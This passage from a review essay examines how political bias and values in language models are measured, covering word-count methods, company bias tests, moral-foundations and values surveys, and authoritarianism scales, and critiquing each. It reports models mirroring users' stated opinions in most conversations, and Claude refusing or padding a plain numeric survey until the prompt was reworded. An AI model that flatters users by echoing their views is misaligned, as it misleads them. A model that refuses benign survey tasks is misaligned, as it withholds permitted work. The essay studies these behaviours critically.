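Counting words can measure slant without a judge. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compiled 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". He then had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared their language with each party's. Every chat model's language was closer to that of the Democrats.

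However, a model that Rozado had deliberately trained to be right-wing came out only slightly Republican, while its left-wing counterpart was strongly Democratic. He suggests that Democrats' terms may be more common in everyday English. "Health insurance," for example, is an everyday phrase, while "fiscal year" is an accounting term. If so, the measure's zero point is wrong, and ordinary English scores as slightly left-wing. The method also ignores what a text concludes. An essay against new climate laws could score as Democratic because it repeatedly mentions what it opposes.

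### How the companies test their own models

AI companies have political and commercial reasons to show that their models are neutral. The Trump administration has demanded AI free of ideological bias but has not explained how to define or measure such bias, as Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture*. The companies have therefore written their own definitions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly worded liberal to strongly worded conservative. A grader gives a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that bias in the GPT-5 models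 was about 30 per cent lower. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test. The score also doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that always favoured the left and one that favoured each side half the time could get the same result. Selective coverage counts as a fault only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". For the carbon emissions question, whether an answer has this fault depends on which doubts count as legitimate, and OpenAI decides that when it writes the rubric.

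OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and computer code, so the figure is weak evidence of how often its political answers are biased. If one response in a thousand were political and a tenth of those were biased, the overall rate would be only 0.01 per cent.

Anthropic uses equal treatment as its standard. Its test gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and a grader compares the responses. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Claude graded the responses but gave two competitors slightly higher scores than its own, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

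Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from the original grader's on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders therefore applied different standards of equal treatment. For example, a polite non-answer to a conservative may have the same tone as a full essay for a liberal without giving the conservative any help.

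An outside test by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, scores these two aspects separately. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. For example, GPT-5.5 answered a request to attack Christianity with a long list of harms, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered criticisms that separated the religion from extremist movements. The leading models scored between 64 and 88 per cent on helpfulness, but all scored below 50 per cent on using similar rhetoric for both sides. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent on rhetoric, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5, and two versions of Grok had the lowest and highest scores, 25 and 47.

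These percentages are averages of a three-step rating, so a score of 38 doesn't mean that 38 per cent of pairs were balanced. The low scores also don't contradict Anthropic's high ones. Phan and colleagues regard Anthropic's test as similar to their helpfulness measure, and the models did badly mainly on rhetoric.

Equal treatment has an important advantage over the other standards because nobody has to locate the political centre. A model can be harsh or gentle about religion, as long as it treats every religion the same way. But somebody still has to choose which subjects to compare, and those subjects may deserve different treatment. For example, a model could be asked for one essay showing that humans are warming the planet and another showing that they aren't. If it wrote both with equal confidence, it would fully meet the standard even though the second essay would be wrong.

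### Accuracy and the choice of facts

Some of what these tests count as slant may therefore be accuracy. The critic of the *Post*'s test makes this argument about tariffs. Ample evidence shows that tariffs tend to do economic harm, and before Donald Trump most Republicans cited it proudly. A test that treats support for tariffs as the right-wing answer now scores a model as left-wing for reporting the same evidence, even though only the party's position has changed.

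Some researchers try to avoid the problem by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics. They classed climate change and vaccine safety as matters of scientific consensus, and abortion and the death penalty as matters of value. In separate conversations, a simulated user argued for a claim, argued against it, or was undecided, and the researchers credited a model with an opinion only if it reached the same position in all three. Most apparent opinions failed this test. The median model mirrored the user 50 per cent of the time when asked directly for its view, and 79 per cent in a debate.

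The separation works for the claim that humans are warming the planet, but not for most policy questions, because people also disagree about which facts matter. One answer about a tariff on imported steel might explain that it raises the price of cars and washing machines and leads firms that buy steel to cut jobs. Another might explain that it keeps a mill open in a town with no other large employer, and that a country at war may need its own steel. Every statement in both answers could be true. Economists can estimate the size of each effect, but those estimates don't determine how much more people should pay for a washing machine to keep the mill open. An answer that covers only prices implicitly puts consumers ahead of the town.

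Accuracy also can't explain slant on questions that facts don't settle. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose such topics, and readers from both parties still saw a leftward slant. The models in *IssueBench* opposed the death penalty more consistently than Democrats did, though no evidence requires that position. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

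If models' answers reflected only the evidence, they would also lean right wherever the evidence favours the right. Rent control would be a good test, since many economists think it reduces the supply of housing. None of these studies checks systematically whether models report findings that are awkward for the left as readily as findings that are awkward for the right, so it is unclear how much of the slant on factual questions is due to accuracy. Accuracy probably explains most of the slant on climate science but very little of it on the death penalty.

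The reasons a model gives can show more about its values than the side it takes. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. In terms of moral foundations theory, it appealed to care and fairness but not to order.

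## Moral foundations and basic values in models' answers

A model's reasons on a single issue, such as the death penalty, can sound like a liberal's. The match is weaker when researchers use a questionnaire to measure the model's whole moral profile, including the weight it gives to loyalty, authority and purity. The match also depends on how they score the answers.

### A conservative profile in GPT-3.5

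An early study suggested that a model leaned right. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave a moral foundations survey about 1,000 times to a version of GPT-3.5 closely related to the first ChatGPT. The survey began with a question about political identity, answered on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It then had three questions for each foundation about how relevant various concerns are to deciding whether something is right or wrong.

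GPT-3.5 chose the label "strongly conservative" for itself in 99.6 per cent of runs. With the labels in reverse order, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3 per cent. It nearly always picked the last label on the list, so its choices are not evidence of a political leaning.

Park and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings with the average ratings of about 32,000 people, using three measures of similarity. On all three, the model's ratings were closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals, even in runs where it had called itself liberal. They also cite research that found the same resemblance to conservatives in several other models of the GPT-3 family.

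Their main guess is that the internet text used for training leans right, because conservative material is more visible and attracts more engagement. They also suggest that the result may reflect the survey's design more than the model, since the survey asks about one concern at a time and GPT-3.5 may rate whatever it is asked about as important.

The table shows the averages on a scale from 0 to 5. The last row gives the gap between each group's average for care and fairness and its average for the other three foundations.

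| Foundation | Human liberals | Human moderates | Human conservatives | GPT-3.5, "liberal" runs | GPT-3.5, "conservative" runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.93 | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Fairness | 4.04 | 3.77 | 3.44 | 4.33 | 4.26 |
| Loyalty | 2.06 | 2.56 | 3.03 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| Authority | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.81 | 3.36 | 3.34 |
| Purity | 1.44 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 3.07 |
| Gap | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 1.17 |

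The second explanation only partly fits these figures, because GPT-3.5 did not rate everything highly. Its loyalty scores are about as low as those of human liberals. In the "liberal" runs, authority and purity account for 87 per cent of the total difference from human liberals. GPT-3.5 rated authority well above the conservative average, and no human group in the data combines such high authority scores with such low loyalty scores.

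The label made little difference to the ratings. The gap grew by 0.23 points between the "conservative" and "liberal" runs, about a seventh of the difference between human conservatives and liberals.

### Two ways to score the same answers

Suppose Clara fills in the same survey. She gives care and fairness the maximum of 5, and loyalty, authority and purity 3 each. We could place her politically by adding up how far her scores are from each group's averages. Her differences from the liberals are 1.07, 0.96, 0.94, 1.12 and 1.56, which add up to 5.65. Her differences from the conservatives are 1.52, 1.56, 0.03, 0.19 and 0.12, which add up to only 3.42, so this absolute measure classifies her as a conservative.

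A relative measure compares her scores with one another. She averages 5 on care and fairness and 3 on the other foundations, a gap of 2. That is close to the liberals' gap of 2.19 and far from the conservatives' 0.55, so by this measure she is a liberal.

The two methods disagree because Clara gives high marks to everything. A 3 is a low mark for her, but it is almost exactly what the average conservative gives loyalty, authority and purity. The relative measure is the better guide here, since a value profile describes how much weight someone gives each value compared with the others.

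The gap has its own weakness because scores can't go above the top of the scale. If an average liberal added two points to every answer, care and fairness would both reach the maximum of 5, while the other three foundations would rise to an average of 3.79. The gap would shrink from 2.19 to 1.21, and this liberal would look slightly to the right of a moderate. Relative scoring therefore corrects for a mild tendency to agree but not an extreme one.

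Using the gap instead changes GPT-3.5's classification from conservative to moderate. On two of the three similarity measures that Park and colleagues used, the "liberal" runs were already marginally closer to moderates than to conservatives. Neither method classifies GPT-3.5 as liberal, because its ratings for authority and purity are too high.

### Newer models and the human averages

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and Wizard-Vicuna, an open model with few safety restrictions. They asked the models to reply with only a number to show how far they agreed with statements, such as one about a soldier who obeys an order he disagrees with because that is his duty. Claude at first refused or added explanations, so the researchers reworded the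 prompt until it complied.

They then pooled the four models' default answers and compared them with those of liberals and conservatives in Graham, Haidt and Nosek's 2009 research. The table shows how many points higher the models scored than each group.

| Foundation | Models above liberals | Models above conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
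| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 |

The models scored above both groups on every foundation. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models' default answers match neither side and show no broad bias towards either. They suspect the scores were high because models tend to agree with any statement on such a scale, or because their own prompt encouraged agreement.

Relative scoring of the same figures turns a result that seemed politically neutral into a conservative one. The models scored higher than conservatives on all five foundations by fairly similar amounts, averaging 0.70 points. After subtracting that average, the remaining differences add up to only 0.60 points, while the same calculation for liberals gives 2.59 points. The models' answers therefore look much like a conservative's with a constant added. Their default answers were also close to those they gave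 when told to answer as a conservative, differing significantly only on fairness.

The ceiling may explain some of this. If models agree with nearly everything, their scores can rise only a little on care and fairness, which people already rate highly, but can still go far above the average liberal's on purity. A left-leaning model that agreed too readily would then have a conservative-looking profile. Pooling is another problem, because the average of four models with different profiles can describe none of them. It is also unclear which scale was used, since the paper describes one from 1 to 6 but its printed prompt offers 0 to 5. A one-point mismatch would shift every figure in the table equally, so it would affect the absolute comparison but not the relative one.

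### Asking models to rank the foundations

Asking models to rank the foundations avoids the tendency to rate them all highly. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) described the five foundations to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, and asked each to rank them by importance in its own "ethical logic". All seven put care first and fairness second. The paper's title comes from Jonathan Haidt's reply when the researchers emailed him their results.

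But human conservatives also put care and fairness at the top. In the averages given earlier, conservatives score highest on care, followed by fairness, loyalty, purity and authority, while liberals score highest on fairness, followed by care, loyalty, authority and purity. The two groups differ mainly in how far their scores drop after second place, which a ranking doesn't show.

The models also differed on the last three places. Four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, put purity third, although human liberals rate it lowest of the foundations. This may be because the description of purity mentioned self-discipline and self-improvement as well as religion. GPT-4o gave "self-regulation" as a reason for placing purity above loyalty and authority.

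A more basic limitation is that the question asks models to describe themselves. GPT-4o introduced its ranking by calling itself a model "optimized for ethical coherence and democratic values", and Gemini called care a core directive in its programming. These statements are evidence of how the assistant character presents itself, but weak evidence of what it would prioritize when advising someone. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that models have a limited ability to explain how they reach their answers. The researchers also asked the models what percentage of their moral reasoning each foundation accounted for and how this compared with typical human reasoning. The human figures in that comparison were the models' own estimates.

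None of these three studies shows models rating authority and purity as low as human liberals do. The newest model tested dates from the first half of 2025, so current models may answer differently.

### Basic values in ChatGPT's texts

Research on Schwartz's ten values began with simpler methods. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, asked ChatGPT to elaborate on each of 57 statements from a values questionnaire, five times per statement. They counted the words in its answers that appeared in a dictionary of 1,068 words, each linked to one of the ten values. "Danger" and "caution", for example, count towards security.

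Universalism was the most common value, with 1,385 words, followed by self-direction with 1,285 and benevolence with 1,095, while tradition came last with 322. Fischer and colleagues treat universalism, benevolence, self-direction and stimulation as signs of a liberal slant, and conformity, tradition, security and power as signs of a conservative one. The counts look liberal by that standard, but the researchers saw little sign of bias, partly because people in general population surveys also tend to rate the more common values highly.

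The counts are poor evidence of ChatGPT's own priorities because the prompts supplied the values. The questionnaire splits universalism into three narrower values and leaves tradition as one, so ChatGPT received three times as many statements about universalism as about tradition. The dictionary also counts "society" as a universalism word, even in a sentence about protecting society from criminals. The study mainly showed that ChatGPT stayed on the subject, since for every value, the texts written from questionnaire statements contained more words for that value than for any other.

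### Basic values in everyday advice

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, found a deeper problem with inferring values from the wording of a text, which is that a text can be about tradition, for example, without appealing to traditional people. They took samples from two collections of texts that earlier researchers had labelled with values, and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. The label matched the values of the people who identified with the text in only 5 per cent of cases in one collection and 10 per cent in the other.

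Their own test is based on who agrees with a text. They collected 104 real questions from chatbot users, Reddit posters and readers of the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and these raters also completed a standard Schwartz questionnaire. If people who valued security tended to identify with a reply, it became a test item for security. The researchers then had 44 models rate the replies in the same way, using six versions of the prompt, three of which reversed the order of the options. They adjusted the scores for each model's average rating, as researchers do in surveys of people.

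Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. The other values, including universalism and conformity, were close to neutral. The models therefore met two of the four predictions for a left-leaning respondent: high benevolence and low tradition. Han and colleagues think the pattern probably comes from training that rewards ethical or socially desirable answers.

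The general pattern may understate the preferences of the larger models, since smaller ones gave similar scores to all ten values. Some of the test items may also be unreliable. The researchers checked 520 replies against ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 correlations passed the test for a meaningful link. At a significance level of 5 per cent, up to about 260 would pass by chance even if no reply were really related to any value.

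### The study of 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran a much larger test and reported quite a different profile. They combined each of 242 questions from the World Values Survey with 625 background situations, which varied in factors such as economic pressure and social rank. Each of 106 models answered about 150,000 of these prompts. The researchers then converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

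Of the 12 closed commercial models in the main results, nine scored highest on stimulation, which covers excitement and novelty. Universalism was among the top three values for four of the 12, and benevolence for only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 22 models listed, closed or open, had security or tradition in its top three. High stimulation and low tradition scores would be expected of a liberal, but the relatively low rankings of universalism and benevolence would not.

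The main difficulty is matching survey questions to values. Zhang and colleagues used five language models to label each question with the values it measures, and kept the majority labels. All five assigned stimulation and conformity to a question about the importance of friends, though benevolence would be a more natural choice. A model that rates friends as very important therefore gains points for valuing excitement and obeying social norms.

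Other parts of the results are also hard to trust. The text describes the largest group of human respondents as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists its leading values as power, universalism and conformity. Stimulation, which appears to be the top value in most commercial models, was also one of the three values that the background situations shifted most, while universalism and benevolence hardly moved.

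The two large studies also found different effects of reasoning. Han and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored higher on benevolence than its other models. Zhang and colleagues told models to think step by step and found the largest increases in hedonism and achievement, with little change in benevolence. Han and colleagues' study is earlier and smaller, but it is better evidence of models' priorities because Zhang and colleagues' scores depend on the doubtful assignment of questions to values.

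### Concern for others combined with caution

Several of these results combine values that psychologists associate with opposite political sides. In the advice test, models put both benevolence and security near the top. Fischer and colleagues used their word counts to map the values, placing those whose words appeared in the same texts close together, and universalism was near security and conformity. In the moral foundations ratings, models scored high on care and fairness but also on authority and purity. The study of 106 models is the exception, since security was not a leading value for any model it lists.

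This combination of benevolence, conformity and security is less strange than the labels "left" and "right" suggest. All three values concern a person's relations with other people, and Schwartz's circle doesn't place benevolence opposite conformity or security. Security and self-direction are the more puzzling pair in the advice test, because they are on opposite sides of the circle.

A model's answers could express basic values because of its job as an assistant. If a user wants to leave a steady job and open a bakery, a typical assistant would wish her well, tell her the decision is hers, and suggest saving six months' rent first. That reply expresses benevolence, self-direction and security, but it would be odd to call it left-wing or right-wing.

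An experiment with GPT-4o supports this reading. When Han and colleagues instructed it to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 points while its security score rose by 1.08. They took this to mean that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. The result could equally have arisen because many of the security items give careful, protective advice, which a model told to be kind would endorse.

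Conformity is similarly ambiguous, because a high score may reflect politeness rather than deference. The detailed version of Schwartz's theory divides conformity into obeying rules and avoiding upsetting or harming other people. Developers train assistants to do the second, whatever their politics. When Fischer and colleagues prompted ChatGPT with only the name of this second kind, its texts contained more words for universalism than for conformity.

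Alternatively, models may really combine left-wing positions with conservative values, like the railwayman described at the start. The low scores for tradition in the advice test count against this, because tradition was one of his highest values.

Security also has two parts, the safety of one's own surroundings and the stability of society. A model that gives weight to a user's savings and fire safety, but little to national stability or strict obedience to rules, would fit the left-wing profile fairly well, while one that gives great weight to all of these would not. None of these studies measures models' own priorities finely enough to distinguish these two cases.

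## Authority, hierarchy and uncertainty in models' answers

Models rated the authority foundation higher than human liberals do, which does not fit well with their left-wing policy answers. Questionnaires on authoritarianism and group hierarchy measure these attitudes more directly, and models' answers to them look more like those of the left. Models mostly reject obedience to leaders and the dominance of some groups over others, although they agree more often with statements about tradition and social norms. The evidence on whether their answers show a dislike of uncertainty is thin.

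### Fifteen scales and four kinds of task

In AuAu, the broadest study, Einwiller and colleagues tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. They collected statements from 15 scales that psychologists had written for people, including Adorno's F scale, Rokeach's dogmatism scale and several versions of Altemeyer's scale.

In the first test, models showed how far they agreed with each statement by choosing from a fixed list of answers. In the second, they reasoned about each statement in their own words, and three judge models (one Western, one Middle Eastern and one Chinese) rated whether the answer agreed with it. An answer counted as authoritarian only if all three judges rated it that way. The third test turned 12 of the statements into 120 short scenarios, each with five possible courses of action. The fourth used 1,000 writing tasks from *IssueBench*, such as writing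 a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. Another judge model checked whether the text endorsed authoritarian views without enough criticism.

The main result is the rate at which a model's answers fell on the authoritarian side, counting mild and strong agreement alike. With free answers, the rate ranged from 15 per cent for YandexGPT 5 Lite to 79 per cent for GigaChat, both Russian models. On the realistic tasks, the highest rate was 7.7 per cent, for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok, GigaChat and the European model EuroLLM had noticeably higher rates than the rest. These three come from different regions, so a model's origin did not reliably predict its answers.

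The free-answer rates are very uncertain because, in a check against human labels, the judges caught only 38 per cent of authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting 3 points from the share of answers flagged and dividing by 0.35, the difference between the two figures. If the judges flagged 10 per cent of a model's answers, its corrected rate would be (10 − 3) ÷ 0.35, or 20 per cent. Dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in the share flagged, and the margin of error for GigaChat's 79 per cent runs from 52 to 100.

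Five of the scales measure submission, aggression and conventionalism separately. The table shows the average rate for each, in per cent, across the 14 finished models. It leaves out the other three models, which are earlier training stages of one of the 14.

| | Fixed options | Free answers | Scenarios | Realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 25 | 18 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Aggression | 30 | 7 | 44 | 0.5 |
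| Conventionalism | 34 | 30 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Answering at random | 45 | – | 40 | – |

Conventionalism is the most common of the three when models respond to statements, aggression is the most common in the scenarios, and submission is the most common in realistic writing.

The figure for conventionalism is high partly because its items are mild. One scale includes the statements "People should respect social norms" and "Traditions are the foundation of a healthy society and should be respected." Many people on the left would agree with the first, and some with the second. The submission items are stronger, such as the statement that people should leave important decisions to leaders.

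Einwiller and colleagues suggest that developers trained models to avoid aggressive answers, and that the scenarios were unfamiliar enough to get around this training. But the aggression scenarios come from only four statements, so the answers to two of them could produce a rate near 50 per cent. One of these statements calls for protecting the rights of radicals and deviants "in all ways", so a moderate who accepted some limits on those rights would score as authoritarian.

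The submission in realistic writing may also come from the task. A policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics could easily sound deferential whoever wrote it. The rates on these tasks may be low only because most of them offer little opportunity to express an authoritarian view. The researchers checked this by comparing 115 riskier tasks, on subjects such as corporal punishment and racism, with the other 885. Grok and GigaChat gave somewhat more authoritarian answers to the riskier tasks, but the difference was not consistent across models. A model's rate on fixed-option questions did not predict its rate on realistic tasks.

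### Zero or the average person

Einwiller and colleagues compare these rates with zero because they reason that a respondent with no authoritarian attitudes would reject every authoritarian statement and accept every statement of the opposite view. They therefore describe even rates lower than random answering would produce as substantial support for authoritarianism. Comparing with zero makes sense for an audit of possible harm, where a company may want a chatbot never to recommend blind obedience.

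An AuAu score above zero doesn't show whether a model resembles people on the left, because they don't score zero on authoritarianism either. If the British scores on Bizumic and Duckitt's short scale follow a bell curve, about 35% of Labour voters and 29% of Liberal Democrats are on the authoritarian side of neutral. These percentages can't be compared directly with AuAu scores, which are based on the share of answers rather than the share of people. But a model that agrees with a quarter of authoritarian statements could easily be less authoritarian than the average voter.

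One study, *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025), did compare models with people, using Altemeyer's authoritarianism scale. When they were not assigned a political role, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok scored roughly half as high as a human sample. Answers ran from 1 to 7, so half a typical human score is close to the minimum and indicates very low authoritarianism.

A model would also have to give some odd answers to get a rate of zero. Rokeach's scale counts wanting to do something "of great benefit to the world" as dogmatic, and a scale of concern for collective security counts agreement that society needs to be safer for ordinary people. A model that agreed with both statements would have a rate above zero without deferring to authority.

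Some of the published coding also looks wrong. AuAu contains two versions of a scale measuring belief in a dangerous world, and both include the statement that the social world is basically "safe, stable, and secure". One version correctly reverses the score for this statement, but the description of the other lists no reversed items, so a model that called the world safe would get a higher authoritarian rate. The list for a German scale marks as authoritarian the view that children should learn to be independent and critical of their parents. These problems affect the overall rates but not the table above, whose five scales include neither one.

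### The F scale in English and Mandarin

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 statements adapted from the F scale. The models rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with a midpoint of 3.5. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03. Grok 3 Beta and Llama 4 Maverick scored higher, at up to about 2.9.

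The researchers mention an average of 3.84 for people around 1950. That figure isn't quite comparable with the models' scores, because Adorno's group converted the six possible answers to scores from 1 to 7, leaving out 4. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average would be lower, probably close to the midpoint, but still above the models' scores. The models' low scores are also hard to dismiss as a side effect of the format. Agreement on the F scale always counts as authoritarian, so a tendency to agree with everything would have raised them.

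A model with a low average score can still agree somewhat with individual statements. Llama 4 Maverick gave 4.67 to the statement that young people most need strict discipline and the will to work and fight for family and country. Claude gave it 2.67, well above its own average.

All eight models scored higher on authoritarianism in Mandarin than in English, though the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama's average rose to 3.86, just above the midpoint, and Claude's answer on strict discipline rose from 2.67 to 4.00. A model that scores low on authoritarianism in English may therefore not score low when a user writes in Chinese.

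Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, about 14 per cent of the names were political figures whom a judge model classed as authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The researchers suspect that the models took "role model" to mean an important historical figure. When they defined the term as someone who sets a good example, the models named fewer such figures but still named some.

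### Deference in role-played situations

*PoliticsBench* assesses models' values from what they say they would do. It presents 20 situations, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue, the character receives a warning for a minor offence, and finally the system wrongly lists the character as a suspect. At each stage the model writes its private thoughts and its response, and afterwards it reflects on the whole exercise out of character.

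Three judge models score every stage from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The benchmark treats five as conservative (tradition, deference to authority, risk aversion, individual responsibility and moral certainty) and five as liberal (progress, egalitarianism, openness to difference, collective responsibility and nuanced pragmatism).

The paper's text reports average scores of 6.14 for authority deference and 7.12 for tradition, but its results table lists 6.42 and 9.31, a much wider gap. In both versions, authority deference is the lowest of the ten traits, and egalitarianism scores at least 14.5.

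A low score means only that the judges saw little deference in the text. Models that never mention the courts or the police would score low, as would models that openly defy them. The benchmark has no human scores, so we also can't tell whether 6.4 is low for a person in the same situation.

A model's overall leaning is calculated by subtracting 10 from each trait score, multiplying the result by a weight, and adding up the products. The weights are positive for liberal traits and negative for conservative ones. Grok scored 17.87 on moral certainty, the highest of the eight models, and Claude scored the lowest at 10.04. Moral certainty has a weight of −1, so it contributed −7.87 to Grok's total of −17.84. If Grok had scored the same as Claude on this trait, its total would have been about −10.

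This benchmark counts moral certainty as conservative, which builds the disputed link between rigidity and the right into its scores. A revolutionary pamphlet can be as morally certain as a sermon, and the benchmark would count that certainty as right-leaning in both.

Grok, the most right-wing model, scored 5.60 on authority deference, below the average and well below Claude's 7.94. It was less deferential than most of the left-leaning models. Its high score for individual responsibility, 17.37, suggests that its views are more libertarian than traditionally conservative.

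The judges also misplace the centre. When the researchers wrote a deliberately balanced response as a check, the judges gave it +15.5 on the scale from −100 to 100. The seven left-leaning models averaged between 14 and 28 in the trait table, and between 25 and 39 in a separate summary. By the trait table's figures, some models were hardly further left than the balanced response.

### Group hierarchy and the status quo

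Models' answers match the left most clearly on social dominance orientation. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, gave six models a 10-item authoritarianism scale and a 16-item social dominance scale, each in the main language of the model's home country. In their published scores, a high number means less authoritarian or less in favour of hierarchy, although one passage in the paper describes the opposite coding. The table reverses the published scores, so a high number means more authoritarian or more in favour of hierarchy.

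| Model | Language | Authoritarianism (10 to 90) | Social dominance (16 to 112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM | Polish | 10 | 16 |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | French | 12 | 16 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | English | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chinese | 26 | 18 |
| GigaChat 2.0 Max | Russian | 26 | 27 |
| JAIS | Arabic | 38 | 20 |

PLLuM and Le Chat gave the most egalitarian answer to all 16 social dominance items, which gave them the lowest possible score. The models differed much more on authority. JAIS, developed in the United Arab Emirates, was the most authoritarian of the six but scored almost at the minimum for social dominance. This fits Duckitt's view that the two attitudes are separate.

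Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik conclude that models reflect the political culture of the country that produced them. But they tested each model in only one language, so the effect of the country can't be separated from the effect of the language. Einwiller and colleagues asked every question in English and found no pattern by country of origin, while the F-scale study found that switching to Mandarin raised the scores of American models too. Language is therefore at least as good an explanation for DeepSeek's higher score as country of origin.

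Scores at the very bottom of a scale are also less informative than they look. Developers train chatbots never to endorse remarks much like the item "Some groups of people must be kept in their place", so a model could reject it every time and still advise a company to pay its directors two hundred times what it pays its cleaners.

Neuman and colleagues included social dominance among 12 political scales. They also used a scale of system justification, the tendency to defend existing social, economic and political arrangements. Its eight items include "Society is set up so that people usually get what they deserve." All of their seven models except Gemini scored lower on it than a typical American, by about 10 points on a scale from 8 to 72.

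But the score for the "typical American" was each model's own estimate. A model that overestimated how satisfied Americans are with their society would look critical by comparison, even if its own answers were average. The prompt also asked the models to calculate their own totals, including reverse-scored items, so arithmetic mistakes could have affected the scores. The models' explanations don't help much. Gemini attributed its high score to patriotic themes in its training data, while DeepSeek attributed its low score to criticism of society in its data.

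Scores that don't depend on an imagined American are less extreme. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, scored 34 on system justification (neutral is 40), 25 on an eight-item social dominance scale (neutral is 32), and exactly the neutral score of 40 on authoritarianism. Small models may therefore fit the left-wing profile less well than the leading ones.

### Rules, closure and ambiguity

People low in authoritarianism may still be uncomfortable with uncertainty. For example, someone who distrusts every government may want a fixed routine and definite answers. Psychologists measure this desire directly with the need for closure scale. Its 15-item short form appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people. Respondents rate whether they like regular hours, feel relieved after making a decision, or become impatient when a problem has no immediate solution.

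Some of the scale's items assume a daily life that a chat assistant doesn't have, such as keeping regular hours or feeling relieved in the evening. The assistant can still pick a number, but that number describes a character who has such a life. A few items transfer better, such as those about disliking questions with many possible answers or rarely consulting different opinions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes the scale, but its models stand in for particular people, so it tests imitation more than default answers.

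One of AuAu's German scales has 17 items on rigidity, and another asks about liking change and unfamiliar situations. The overall rates combine these items with those about leaders and punishment, so they can't show whether models dislike uncertainty in particular. Some of the rigidity items also make little sense for a model, such as whether it puts its clothes on in the same order every day.

*PoliticsBench* scores models on risk aversion, which it defines as a preference for cautious choices that minimise uncertainty or possible harm. Models averaged 10.85 out of 20, well above their average for authority deference. GPT and Claude scored nearly 13, and Grok scored 9.4. The result resembles those from the tests of basic values, in which models combined concern for others with caution. The risk aversion score would count slightly against a left-wing profile if it really measured dislike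 of uncertainty.

But the definition combines two different things, and the scoring can be erratic. Grok opposed the surveillance throughout the camera scenario, yet one judge scored its risk aversion at 19 in the first stage, then 5, 2 and 2. The first score may reflect Grok's emphasis on the dangers of surveillance, and the later ones its support for fighting the authorities. Neither would measure how it responds to uncertainty.

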